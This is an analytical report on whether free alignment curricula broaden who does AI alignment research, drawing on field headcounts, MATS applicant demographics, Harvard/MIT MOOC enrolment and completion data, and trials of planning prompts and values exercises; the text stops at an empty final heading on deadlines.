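# Do free self-study materials widen who contributes to alignment research?

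## Who does alignment research, and what widening would mean

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety, which also includes governance and security. Reading lists, textbooks and coding exercises are free online, and anyone can work through such an open curriculum without applying. These materials are meant to bring in researchers who would otherwise never have found the field. Judging whether they succeed requires knowing who does the research now, and the records on that are patchy.

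Most alignment research resembles other machine-learning research in that people write code, run experiments on existing models and publish the results. A good part of it is testing. The yearly catalogue *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks by itself and whether it has knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the model. One of their tools is the probe, a small program trained to detect some property from the model's internal numbers, and the catalogue gives detecting hidden goals as one use for it. Other researchers change how models learn, or work out how people can supervise systems whose output they cannot easily check.

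One team used a language model to sort every paper at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. They found 2,328 papers on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 457 on training methods, and only 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it reasons. This count excludes work that appears only on blogs or as preprints, so it probably underrepresents theory the most, but the typical contributor is still someone who can program and run experiments.

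### How many people there are

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the number at around 400 in January 2023. In September 2025 an analyst estimated the staff of individual AI safety organisations from their websites and arrived at a total of about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. On 20 October 2026, Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot Impact, which runs free AI safety courses, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full time on making AI go well.

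Growth explains only part of the gap between the last two figures. The technical side has been growing by about a fifth a year, and at that pace 1,100 people become about 1,350 by October 2026. More of the difference comes from who is counted. The 2025 list has about 105 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and none at xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) separately estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that those four companies have roughly 373, about 200 of them at OpenAI. Mentat also points out that the estimate is not based on a definition of safety work. Replacing the list's count for the four companies with this estimate raises the projected total to about 1,600, which is still short of 2,000.

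The rest may well be people in universities and in China. The 2025 list covers organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, and an academic objected that much of the work happens elsewhere. The conference papers support the objection, since the team that sorted 954 safety papers from 2026 could trace only 150 of them to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 staff at one Cambridge centre, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged, and it counts one technical group, Apart Research, twice.

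The whole AI safety field probably employs between 1,000 and 3,000 people. Alignment research is part of the technical half, and these figures support only a rough guess of 500 to 1,500 full-time researchers.

### Who they are

The survey that comes closest to covering all alignment researchers is more than two years old. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 of them, collected for the company AE Studio. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. Berg and colleagues offered a $40 charity donation for each eligible response and recruited nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, so the sample consists almost entirely of people who read that site. Only about a dozen respondents were women, which is very few on which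 to base the survey's suggestion that female researchers hold meaningfully different views on foundational questions.

The ratio is believable because AI research, the field that alignment research recruits from, seems to be about as male. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 85 per cent of the 502 AI researchers who answered a question on gender were men and 10 per cent were women.

Newer figures exist only for people trying to enter the field. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people with research mentors in each round. Its *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) reports 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among the summer 2026 applicants whose gender MATS could analyse. Women were 31 per cent of this group, three times their share in the AE Studio survey. The comparison makes alignment research look somewhat more gender-balanced than it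 is, because applicants are not yet researchers and MATS also takes people for policy work, which in earlier rounds appealed relatively more to women.

There are no comparable figures for alignment researchers by country. For AI researchers generally, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that 45 per cent of 540 respondents lived in North America, 33 per cent in Europe and 18 per cent in Asia. Five people lived in South America and one in Africa. The survey probably misses many Chinese researchers, since Ma and Yang (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, describe the United States and China as extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent. The 2025 list of safety organisations has the same gap, with only a handful of Chinese groups on it.

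Education is hardly better documented. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey of former MATS fellows, 40 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a doctorate. These figures suggest that few if any respondents had not finished university, but they are second-hand and come from one selective programme. MATS has some data on race, with large gaps. There are no usable figures for family income or parents' schooling, which matter a great deal in research on free courses.

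### Growth and widening

Growth means more contributors. Widening means a change in who they are, by country, gender, income, education or profession. A field that doubles in size while keeping nine men to every woman has grown and has not widened. The MATS figures show how easily the two come apart:

| MATS cohort | Applicants with known gender | Women among them | Applicants who passed the mentors' bar | Women among those who passed |
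|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 47 | 30% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 56 | 21% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 68 | 31% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 107 | 28% |

The pool of applicants grew and widened. The group whom mentors judged good enough more than doubled, from 47 to 107, but the share of women in it shows no trend. The numbers are small, and MATS had to use a proxy for the mentors' judgement in the two earlier cohorts, so the data are too weak to support a claim of discrimination. MATS found broadly comparable pass rates for men and women within each round. Still, the widening among applicants had not yet reached the next stage, which application data alone would not show.

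A field can also widen in one respect while staying narrow in another, so anyone claiming that a programme widened the field has to say in which respect. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) reports the gender and continent of researchers in language technology, a neighbouring field, by topic. Among those who work on bias, fairness and ethics, between 30 and 40 per cent are women, far more than in either survey of AI researchers above. Yet only 10 per cent of them work at Asian institutions, compared with 26.5 per cent of those on other topics, and less than 1 per cent of either group work in Africa.

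The most common reason given for widening the field is a shortage of people. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* says "Too few people are working to make it go well". This is an argument for growth, and it supports widening only if there are able people outside the usual recruiting grounds. Some evidence suggests there are. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field and had, on average, 15 years of experience in areas such as law, government and healthcare. It reports that at least three of them left stable, well-paid jobs to try.

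Another reason to widen the field is that different people might have different ideas. Most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or that current projects covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55 per cent wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. These findings are a better argument for recruiting psychologists or economists than for recruiting programmers from more countries.

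Fairness is a separate reason to widen the field, and it would matter even if the research did not improve. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows should work in Berkeley or London where possible, and only exceptional candidates may work remotely, so some applicants would need a visa to get the same opportunity. The page for the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025) lists exclusionary tendencies, elitism and echo chambers among the field's common problems.

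Another argument, based on legitimacy, is that if AI affects everyone, a narrow group should not decide what it ought to do. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices they suspected of dominating public debate were representative. A more varied research staff would help somewhat with this worry, but not very much, because researchers do not represent their home countries as elected politicians do.

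An opposing view is that only the quality of contributors matters. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* records the opinion that experienced people who can start and lead organisations are worth much more effort than additional juniors. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire. If one good research lead contributes as much as fifty beginners, the beginners' backgrounds matter little.

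That position is coherent, but it assumes that employers can recognise quality. MATS (2026) compared its applications with mentors' later ratings and found that the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on an automated coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, which makes these correlations look weaker than they would be across all applicants. Even so, someone who cares only about quality has reason to wonder whether the current filters reject capable people.

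### From free material to contribution

Several steps separate an open curriculum from useful research. Someone has to hear of the material, start it and finish it. They then need research skill, which includes choosing a question that an experiment can answer and noticing when a result is a mistake, as well as knowing what a course teaches. Then they need a fellowship, a job or a grant, or enough savings to work unpaid. Finally, they have to produce something that other researchers use.

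People can drop out at any of these points, and making the material free removes only the price of starting. It doesn't help people who never hear of the material because they don't read the right forums, or people who don't have time to study it.

The loudest complaints are about selection. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. One professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team. Nine candidates did not know which signals employers wanted, and five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community (events attended, programmes joined, vocabulary) more than professional competence. Most of the candidates came forward after reading an earlier article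 about hiring problems, so frustrated people are probably over-represented. But if screening does work this way, someone who has studied alone for a year could know the subject well and still look like an outsider.

### What a completion rate can and cannot tell

Suppose 1,000 people register for a free course, and 200 of them say at registration that they intend to finish. Of the 1,000, 400 open the first lesson and 80 finish, all of whom had said they intended to. The completion rate is 8 per cent of those who registered, 20 per cent of those who started, or 40 per cent of those who said they intended to finish. All three figures are correct, so two providers with identical results could report completion rates that differ by a factor of five.

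A year later, 8 of the 80 finishers (10 per cent) are doing alignment research, as are 9 of the 920 who did not finish (1 per cent). The finishers were probably keener and better prepared from the start, so this difference does not show that finishing the course makes a person ten times as likely to contribute. Suppose each finisher had a twin with the same degree, interest and spare time who never came across the course, and 6 of the 80 twins went into alignment research anyway. The counterfactual effect of the course, meaning what happened beyond what would have happened without it, is then two researchers. That accounts for 2.5 points of the nine-point gap between finishers and non-finishers. The other 6.5 points are a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who the finishers were.

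The closest a course can get to comparing participants with identical non-participants is to assign places at random, so that the two groups are alike on average. Without random assignment, organisers mostly survey former participants, which adds another bias. In a MATS survey of former fellows, between half and four fifths or more of the respondents in each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

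The two extra researchers in the example make the field larger, but not necessarily wider. If both are men with computer science degrees who live in California, the field is no wider than before.

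## Harvard and MIT's free online courses: who enrolled and who finished

Free university courses are the closest thing to a large trial of whether removing the price changes who learns. In May 2012, staff at Harvard and MIT created edX, a website for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are free or cheap, open to anyone and usually graded automatically. The two universities put more than 250 courses on the site, on subjects from ancient Greek heroes to genomics, and recorded who signed up, where they lived and whether they passed.

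According to *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019), advocates in 2012 imagined lectures by the world's best professors reaching places with little access to higher education, where students could prove what they had learned through computer-graded tests. Daphne Koller, who co-founded the rival platform Coursera, planned to attract people who were not in higher education instead of competing for existing students. Some of them would buy certificates, and that income would keep the material free. The founders were therefore promising to widen the range of people who studied as well as increase their number.

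### Who came back and who passed

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. The data covered 565 course runs, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million learners. In the average run, 52 per cent of registrants never opened the course.

Few learners took a second course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38 per cent registered again the following year. Of the 1.1 million in the 2015–16 intake, the largest, only 12 per cent did. For the next intake, the article gives 7 per cent and its supplementary table 10 per cent, but the decline from 2012–13 is steep either way. Reich told EdSurge (2019) that "there are natural moments to stop taking courses", which is fair. Someone who wanted one course on clinical trials and took it has lost nothing by not returning. The low return rate is more discouraging for anyone who hopes that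 free courses will prepare beginners to do research, because that usually takes more than one course.

Completion was low too, and it did not improve. The table shows the percentage who passed in three overlapping groups.

| Year | Everyone who opened a course | Those who said they intended to finish | Those who paid for the certificate track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
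| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

About half of those who paid passed, roughly ten times the rate for everyone who opened a course. Harvard (2015) had reported the same pattern in 12 courses where an identity-checked certificate cost between $50 and $250. Much of the difference is probably a selection effect, because those who already expect to pass have the most reason to pay, though having paid may well keep some people going.

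### Which countries they came from

The United Nations scores countries on health, education and income, and calls the result the Human Development Index, or HDI. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente sorted enrolments and certificates by the HDI of the learner's country. These are the shares for the lowest and highest of the four bands:

| Year | Low HDI: enrolments | Low HDI: certificates | Very high HDI: enrolments | Very high HDI: certificates |
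|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| 2013–14 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| 2014–15 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 62.8% | 71.2% |
| 2015–16 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| 2016–17 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| 2017–18 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 55.6% | 68.7% |

Enrolment grew in the second year without widening. Enrolments from low-HDI countries tripled, from about 12,600 to 37,800, but their share of the total halved because enrolments from everywhere else grew faster.

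In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's table, very-high-HDI countries supplied 62 per cent of the additional enrolments and about 75 per cent of the additional certificates between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16. Low-HDI countries supplied 1.5 per cent of the additional enrolments. This leaves room for several hundred thousand additional enrolments from medium-HDI countries, whose share rose later. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente therefore somewhat overstate the pattern when they conclude that growth was concentrated "almost entirely in the world's most affluent countries".

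Enrolments fell after 2016, mostly in the richest countries, and the low-HDI share recovered to nearly its starting point. Low-HDI countries had 55,000 enrolments in 2017–18, their highest total in any year, which led to 298 certificates. In 2012–13, learners from those countries had earned 796 certificates from less than a quarter as many enrolments.

Money explains part of that fall. Up to 2014–15, the number of certificates closely matches the number of people who passed a course. By 2016–17 it matches the number who both passed and paid, so the later certificate columns partly measure who could afford one. But the gap had opened before then. In the first year, learners from low-HDI countries earned certificates on 6.3 per cent of their enrolments, slightly better than the 5.2 per cent for very-high-HDI countries. Two years later, when certificates still tracked passes, the rate was 2.6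 per cent for low-HDI countries and 3.5 per cent for very-high-HDI countries. Perhaps the first people in poor countries to hear of edX were unusually determined or well connected, and those who followed were less so.

Cagiltay, Toker and Cagiltay (2023), in *Exploring the Influence of Countries' Economic Conditions on Massive Open Online Course*, instead used the World Bank's income groups to classify 3.5 million enrolments in MIT's courses between 2012 and 2016. Low-income countries supplied 0.64 per cent of enrolments and high-income countries 58 per cent. Learners in low-income countries were only moderately less likely to earn a certificate (2.99 per cent, against 4.15 per cent in high-income countries). Lower-middle-income countries had the lowest rate, 2.52 per cent, so completion does not simply rise with national income. In the same records, about 24 per cent of learners who stated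 a gender were women.

### Neighbourhoods and parents in the United States

Country figures do not show the social background of learners within each country. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) studied the backgrounds of Americans in 68 Harvard and MIT courses from 2012 to 2014. They matched the postal addresses that learners had given to edX to census block groups, which are areas of about 1,500 people for which the census publishes income and education data. This worked for 164,198 people aged 13 to 69, or 57 per cent of the American participants in that age range. Hansen and Reich compared them with the whole American population of the same ages.

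The average participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the gap was $23,000. An extra $20,000 of neighbourhood income was associated with 27 per cent higher odds of taking part, and each extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood with 69 per cent higher odds. These differences held within states, counties and even smaller areas, so they do not exist only because some regions have both higher incomes and more interest in online courses. Participants also tended to live in more densely populated places, which is some evidence against the idea that online courses mainly help people far from a university.

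Neighbourhood is only a rough measure of a family's wealth, since households in the same area can be rich or poor. Hansen and Reich therefore also used parents' education, which about a third of participants had reported in surveys. Among teenagers, 2.9 more years of parental education was associated with almost three times the odds of taking part.

Once people had joined, their background mattered much less. Across all ages, about $30,500 of extra neighbourhood income raised the odds of earning a certificate by only 6 per cent. Teenagers were again an exception, as those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of finishing compared with others of the same age in the same course. If 5 per cent of teenagers without a college-educated parent finished, about 8 per cent of those with one would.

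Most people learning about alignment are adults, so the weak relationship between background and finishing is more relevant here. It suggests that free courses lose disadvantaged adults mainly before they register. If so, advertising courses in different places might help these adults more than improving the courses would. The study can't settle this, because Hansen and Reich observed who joined but didn't run an experiment, and the adults they studied had already shown unusual initiative by signing up.

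They also distinguish two outcomes that people tend to merge when they talk of "democratising" education. In one, which they call a rising tide, everyone gains from a new technology but the already advantaged gain more. In the other, closing gaps, the disadvantaged gain more. They think their results fit the rising tide better, but they mention an exception that calls for caution. Early research on the children's programme *Sesame Street* found that advantaged children watched more of it and learned at least as much, yet later research found that it had narrowed a gap in school readiness.

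### Newer figures

Academics are still working with these old records. Cagiltay, Toker and Çağıltay (2025), in *MOOCs and economic disadvantage*, analyse the same 3.5 million MIT enrolments. More recent data comes mainly from the companies. Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) put the merged platforms' reach at more than 290 million learners, and Coursera's later *Global Skills Report 2026* (2026) drew on more than 300 million in 98 countries. The report ranks countries by their skills, which does little to show how many learners come from poor countries.

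The clearest change is in India, which had 31 million Coursera learners in 2025, up from 17.3 million in 2021 (Chaudhary, 2025, *INDIA IS NOW THE WORLDS LARGEST ON COURSERA*). The United States went from about 18 million to 27.7 million over the same years, while Europe stayed more or less level. India has about 18 per cent of Coursera's learners, based on the total of 170 million given in Business Today's *India leads in GenAI enrollment but faces skill gaps* (2025). This is real widening by country, and it continues a trend in the Harvard and MIT data, where medium-HDI countries (India's band) rose from 17 per cent of enrolments in 2013–14 to 23 per cent in 2017–18. It has little bearing on the poorest countries. The figures also cover only registrations, and roughly half of the people who registered for a typical edX course never looked at it.

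Coursera reports that women's share of enrolments in generative AI courses also rose slightly, from 32 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025. The gender gap narrowed in India and Latin America but widened in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The widening is unfortunate for making alignment research less male, because many AI researchers live in North America.

Newer completion figures look similar. By January 2026, MIT's online programme in supply chain management had recorded 1,288,259 enrolments and issued 80,534 certificates, or about 6 certificates per 100 enrolments, according to MIT CTL (2026). Only 6,056 people had earned the full credential, which requires several courses.

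*From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026), a much smaller study, follows 876 people in a self-paced programme whose first course is an introduction to AI. More than half of them, 460, never enrolled in any course, and 230 completed at least one. Of the 438 who earned at least one point in the first week, 209 eventually completed a course, compared with 21 of the 438 who earned none. Early activity is probably more a sign of motivation than a cause of completion, so pushing people to earn a point in the first week would not necessarily lead them to finish.

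### One set of courses, four completion rates

Reich (2014), a study of nine Harvard courses from the 2013–14 academic year, shows how much a completion rate depends on which learners are in the denominator. Learners who opened a course received a survey on whether they planned to browse, do some of the work, or earn a certificate, or had not decided.

| Counted from | People | Certificates | Completion rate |
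|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | 290,606 | 14,503 | 5.0% |
| Everyone who did anything in the course | 186,266 | 14,503 | 7.8% |
| Everyone with a grade above zero | 53,147 | 14,503 | 27.3% |
| Survey respondents who planned to earn a certificate | 44,354 | about 8,650 | 19.5% |

The numerator in the last row leaves out the many certificate earners who had not answered the survey or had not planned to earn a certificate. For people who had planned to earn one, Reich more often quotes 22 per cent, which is the average of the nine courses' rates with each course weighted equally.

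The completion rate in the last row is also high partly because it covers only the 27 per cent of registrants who answered an optional survey, and answering one is a sign of diligence. Of all respondents, whatever their plans, 13.3 per cent finished. The fair comparison is therefore among respondents, where 19.5 per cent of those who planned to earn a certificate did so, against about 5.5 per cent of other respondents. After adjusting for demographics and course, Reich estimates that someone who planned to finish was 4.5 times as likely to do so as someone who planned to browse. Intention predicted finishing better than age, education or any other personal characteristic he tested.

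### Is completion the wrong measure?

In *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses* (EDUCAUSE Review), Koller and three colleagues made the main case against judging free courses by their completion rates. They argued that registering is often the only way to look at a course, so counting everyone who registers but doesn't finish as a failure is like counting everyone who picks up a book in a shop as having failed to read it. They also argued that if 5 per cent of 100,000 people finish, the teacher has reached more students than most lecturers do in a career.

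Reich's survey partly supports the argument from intent. About 44 per cent of respondents were not planning to earn a certificate, so it makes no sense to count them as failures. But the usual complaint about completion still applies to those who did plan to earn one. Four in five of them fell short, and half of those who fell short had stopped by about a third of the way through the course.

It is harder to tell whether the browsers got what they came for, because few learners replied to Harvard's end-of-course surveys, and most who did were satisfied people who had already persisted for months. Reich did find that intentions can change, with roughly 1,900 respondents earning a certificate they hadn't planned to earn. He suggests that for a course meant to bring new people into a field, such learners may matter more than the completion rate among those who planned to finish. An alignment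 course has that purpose, and its organisers could collect this number with a single question at registration.

A better test is what learners do afterwards, and two studies of courses from outside Harvard and MIT measured this. In *Learning Transfer*, Chen, Davis and colleagues followed people who had registered for a Delft University of Technology course in functional programming, a style of coding built around mathematical functions. They matched email addresses to accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 3,965 learners who had at least watched a video or tried a question. Of these, 336 had written little or no functional code before the course and took it up afterwards. That is 8.5 per cent of the group, or 12 per cent excluding those who already programmed this way. Only 70 of the 336 had passed the course.

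So many people used the skill without finishing the course, as defenders of MOOCs would predict. It is less clear how many did so because of the course, since Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and functional programming was already growing more popular among the experienced programmers in their data before the course began. Half of the 336 used it for less than a tenth of their coding. Among learners who explained in a follow-up survey why they had not used what they learned, 80 per cent cited a lack of opportunity, often because their employer's standards ruled it out. Free teaching doesn't provide opportunities to practise, and the lack of them is likely to be at least as serious for someone who has studied alignment on their own.

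Wang, Baker and Paquette, in *Behavioral Predictors of MOOC Post-Course Development*, come closest to answering the question of who contributes to research. They took 49,952 people who had enrolled in a postgraduate-level course on educational data mining, the analysis of data from teaching software, and checked who submitted a paper to one of the field's main conferences in the next two years. Of the 638 who completed the course, 20 (3.1 per cent) submitted a paper, compared with 128 (0.26 per cent) of the 49,314 who did not complete it. Completers were therefore about 12 times as likely to submit a paper, but 86 per cent of the submitters had not completed the course, and a completion rate would count them as failures.

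Both halves of that result are easy to over-read. Wang and colleagues did not separate newcomers from people already working in the field. A doctoral student in educational data mining might well enrol, watch the two lectures she needed, and submit a paper she was going to write anyway. She would count as a non-completer who contributed. A similar student with time for the assignments would count as a completer who contributed, and the course might have made no difference to either. Submitting a paper is also easier than having one accepted. The study does show that completion and contribution differ and that both can be measured. Few researchers have tried to measure both, and *Do MOOC Conversations Matter?* still describes the link between taking part in a MOOC and advancing in a career as "underexplored".

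### What is left of the defence when the aim is research skill

The argument from intent is convincing for people who can already do research. A machine-learning engineer who wants to understand one interpretability method doesn't need a certificate, and free material she can consult selectively serves her well. The argument is much weaker for beginners, the people a widening programme most needs to reach, because they can't learn to run experiments by browsing. In Reich's nine courses, only 18 per cent of registrants earned a grade above zero, so most did not successfully complete even one piece of marked work.

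Even passing a course is weak evidence of research skill. The Delft course included labs where learners wrote their own programs, but because a computer had to mark everything, the teachers assessed those labs with multiple-choice questions. Research problems have no answer key, and learners who have only worked on problems with one have had little practice at noticing when a result is wrong.

Scale is the better argument for free materials. *Harvard/MIT Report Analyzes 4 Years of MOOC Data* (Schaffhauser, 2017) gives an average of 21,040 participants for a computer science course, against 7,905 for one in another technical or scientific subject. Alignment research is a small field, so a course could make a difference even if few participants went on to contribute. If an alignment course produced 148 people who submitted papers, and even a quarter of them would not otherwise have done so,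 the addition to the field would be noticeable. Reach alone is not evidence that this happens, but MIT still prefers to describe its free materials in terms of reach, as in MIT News' *A bet that has paid off 500 million times over*.

Large enrolment does not by itself widen the field, though the absolute numbers could still matter. Learners in low-HDI countries earned 3,115 certificates in the first three years, which is more than the number of people working in AI safety. A few dozen capable researchers from those countries would change the make-up of such a small field. But a certificate from a course on Greek heroes, for example, does not prepare someone for alignment research, and nobody knows how many of the people who earned certificates had the skills or the wish to go further.

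The people these courses rarely reach may gain the most from them. Inside Higher Ed describes a Coursera survey of people who completed a course, in which those from less-advantaged backgrounds were the most likely to report benefits. Disadvantaged learners who finish a MOOC are an unusual group, so the result may not apply to those who drop out. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente doubt that technology alone will help many more disadvantaged learners finish. In their reading of the research, the most important support comes from advisers, tutors and fellow students, and human support is expensive to provide in a course meant to be free.

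## Experiments with planning prompts, deadlines and values exercises

A website can deliver some forms of support to any number of learners without staff. In a planning prompt, people write down, before a course begins, when and how they will fit in the work. In a values exercise, they write about how the course serves what matters most to them. Commitment devices let people restrict their own later choices, for example by accepting a deadline with a penalty, blocking distracting websites or paying a refundable deposit, as participants in one Australian alignment programme do. The makers of a free alignment curriculum could add most of these cheaply, so it is worth knowing whether they work.

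### The reasoning behind them

Planning prompts are for people who mean to finish a course but don't. In Reich's nine Harvard courses, four in five of those who planned to earn a certificate did not earn one. Someone who has only resolved to study "this week" has to decide again every evening, often when tired. Writing down a time and place, such as "Tuesday at eight, in the library", settles that decision in advance and gives the person a chance to notice conflicts with other commitments.

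The values exercise is meant to address a different problem. In *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs*, Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues (2017) suspected that some learners in poorer countries face social identity threat, the fear of seeming less competent because of the group they belong to. This fear can take up working memory and lower performance. A learner in Nairobi who gets stuck in a Stanford course might conclude that the course is not for people like her, while a learner in California might see only a hard problem. Writing about her values should remind the learner in Nairobi why she enrolled and ease the fear.

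Commitment devices are a remedy for what economists call present bias. Suppose an evening of study takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 10, but only months later. A person with present bias counts everything that happens after today at, say, half its value. Studying tonight then looks like a loss (5 − 6 = −1), while studying tomorrow looks like a gain (5 − 3 = 2). She puts it off, and tomorrow she makes the same calculation. If she had agreed in advance to a penalty of 4 for skipping tonight, putting it off would be worth less (2 − 4 = −2) than studying tonight (−1), so she would study. Only people who foresee their own procrastination have a reason to agree to such a penalty.

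Hyndman and Bisin (2025) point out in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* that a deadline also takes away the option of doing the work later, when it might be easier. A learner who falls ill or has to work an extra weekend may lose more from a deadline than she gains. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether deadlines help.

### Promising results in a few courses

Yeomans and Reich (2017) gave planning prompts to some learners in three Harvard courses. Completion rose by 29 per cent among committed students, according to the summary in *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*. This is a relative increase, so if 20 per cent of these students would have finished without the prompt, about 26 per cent would finish with it.

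Kizilcec and colleagues tested the values exercise in two courses, a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Before each course started, they randomly assigned some learners to do the values exercise and others to read and summarise accounts by earlier students who had worried about whether they belonged in the course but had come to feel more comfortable. Both activities greatly improved persistence among learners in less developed countries. In one course, the values exercise raised these learners' completion rate from 17 to 41 per cent, which more than closed the gap with learners in richer countries, according to Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds*.

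If this result held generally, a few minutes of writing would do more for learners in poorer countries than most organisers could achieve with paid staff. There are reasons for caution even within the study. Kizilcec told Stanford News that learners from less developed countries "tend to be well educated and highly motivated", so the exercise closed a gap between countries but did not necessarily reach disadvantaged people within them. "Less developed" is also a broad category. By Kizilcec and colleagues' count, it covers 39 per cent of all MOOC enrolments from 2012 to 2015, whereas countries in the lowest HDI band always supplied less than 4 per cent of enrolments in Harvard and MIT's MOOCs. In one of the two courses, the exercise slightly lowered completion among learners in developed countries, perhaps because it distracts people who feel no threat.

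### The same exercises in 247 courses

The follow-up was about a hundred times as large. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports two and a half years of tests of planning prompts, values exercises and related activities in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) gives the number of students as 269,169. The researchers expected medium-to-large effects like those in the earlier trials. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and 'Deflating' — Result*, that they had planned to take six to nine months, publish and "be heroes".

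The planning prompts made learners more active at the start of a course but did not raise the share who finished. Reich told Young that the extra activity lasted a week or two. Values exercises raised completion among learners in developing countries, but only in courses where they otherwise finished at lower rates than learners in richer countries.

Kizilcec and colleagues conclude that moving from a handful of courses to a wide range can shrink the average effect to roughly a tenth. In a course with 1,000 committed learners, 200 of whom would finish anyway, a 29 per cent increase would add 58 finishers, and a tenth of that increase would add about 6.

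The exception for values exercises deserves some trust because the researchers publicly recorded new hypotheses between waves of data collection, before testing them. This guards against the common mistake of searching finished data until some group of learners shows a benefit. The exception is hard to use, however, because the researchers had very little success using machine learning to predict which courses would have a gap between countries or which exercise would suit which learner. The organiser of a new alignment course would therefore not know beforehand whether a values exercise was likely to help. She could give the exercise to a random half of her learners and compare the two groups, but a course with a few hundred participants would probably be too small to give a clear answer.

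*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* concludes that supporting diverse students properly "will require more than a light-touch intervention". This seems right for the exercises tested, but the results do not show that more intensive support works.

### Why the smaller trials looked better

Part of the answer may be luck combined with selective publication. About 16 per cent of the learners in the 2017 Stanford course, or some 370 people, lived in less developed countries. If the researchers split them evenly among the values exercise, the belonging exercise and a comparison group, each group had only about 120. With a completion rate of 17 per cent, chance would typically move the difference between two groups of that size by about 5 percentage points, so a difference would have to be nearly 10 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2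 points, any trial that found a significant gain would exaggerate it about fivefold. Journals would also be less likely to publish trials that found nothing.

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A rise from 17 to 41 per cent is too big to be plausibly due to chance, even in groups of 120, and the researchers also found large benefits in a second course. Kizilcec and Reich put more weight on context. An exercise that works by removing a gap can't help in a course that has no gap. If the values exercise added 10 points for learners in developing countries in one course out of five, and nothing in the other four, the average gain would be 2 points. The results of the small and large trials would then both be accurate for the courses they covered.

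Researchers who measure the effect of a planning prompt after two weeks could easily report success where those who wait for final results would not. A plan may get someone through the first lesson, but she makes it before she knows how hard the later work will be. Baker, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Does Inducing Students to Schedule Lecture Watching in Online Classes*, asked students in a for-credit online university course to schedule their lecture watching, and found higher scores early in the course. Preliminary results from a series of such trials, in *The Effects of a Scheduling Intervention on Student Performance*, show a better start followed by worse final grades. An earlier trial by Baker, Evans and Dee (2016) tested a scheduling prompt in a free course and found no early gain and weak signs of harm later.

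The plans also vary in quality. Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?*, analysed 650 plans written by learners. Only a quarter of the learners named a time of day, but those who did were more likely to finish. A prompt that insists on a time might therefore work better than an open-ended one. It might equally have no effect, because learners who name a time probably already have more orderly lives, and the prompt would not free up time for anyone else.

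### Deadlines and a retracted study

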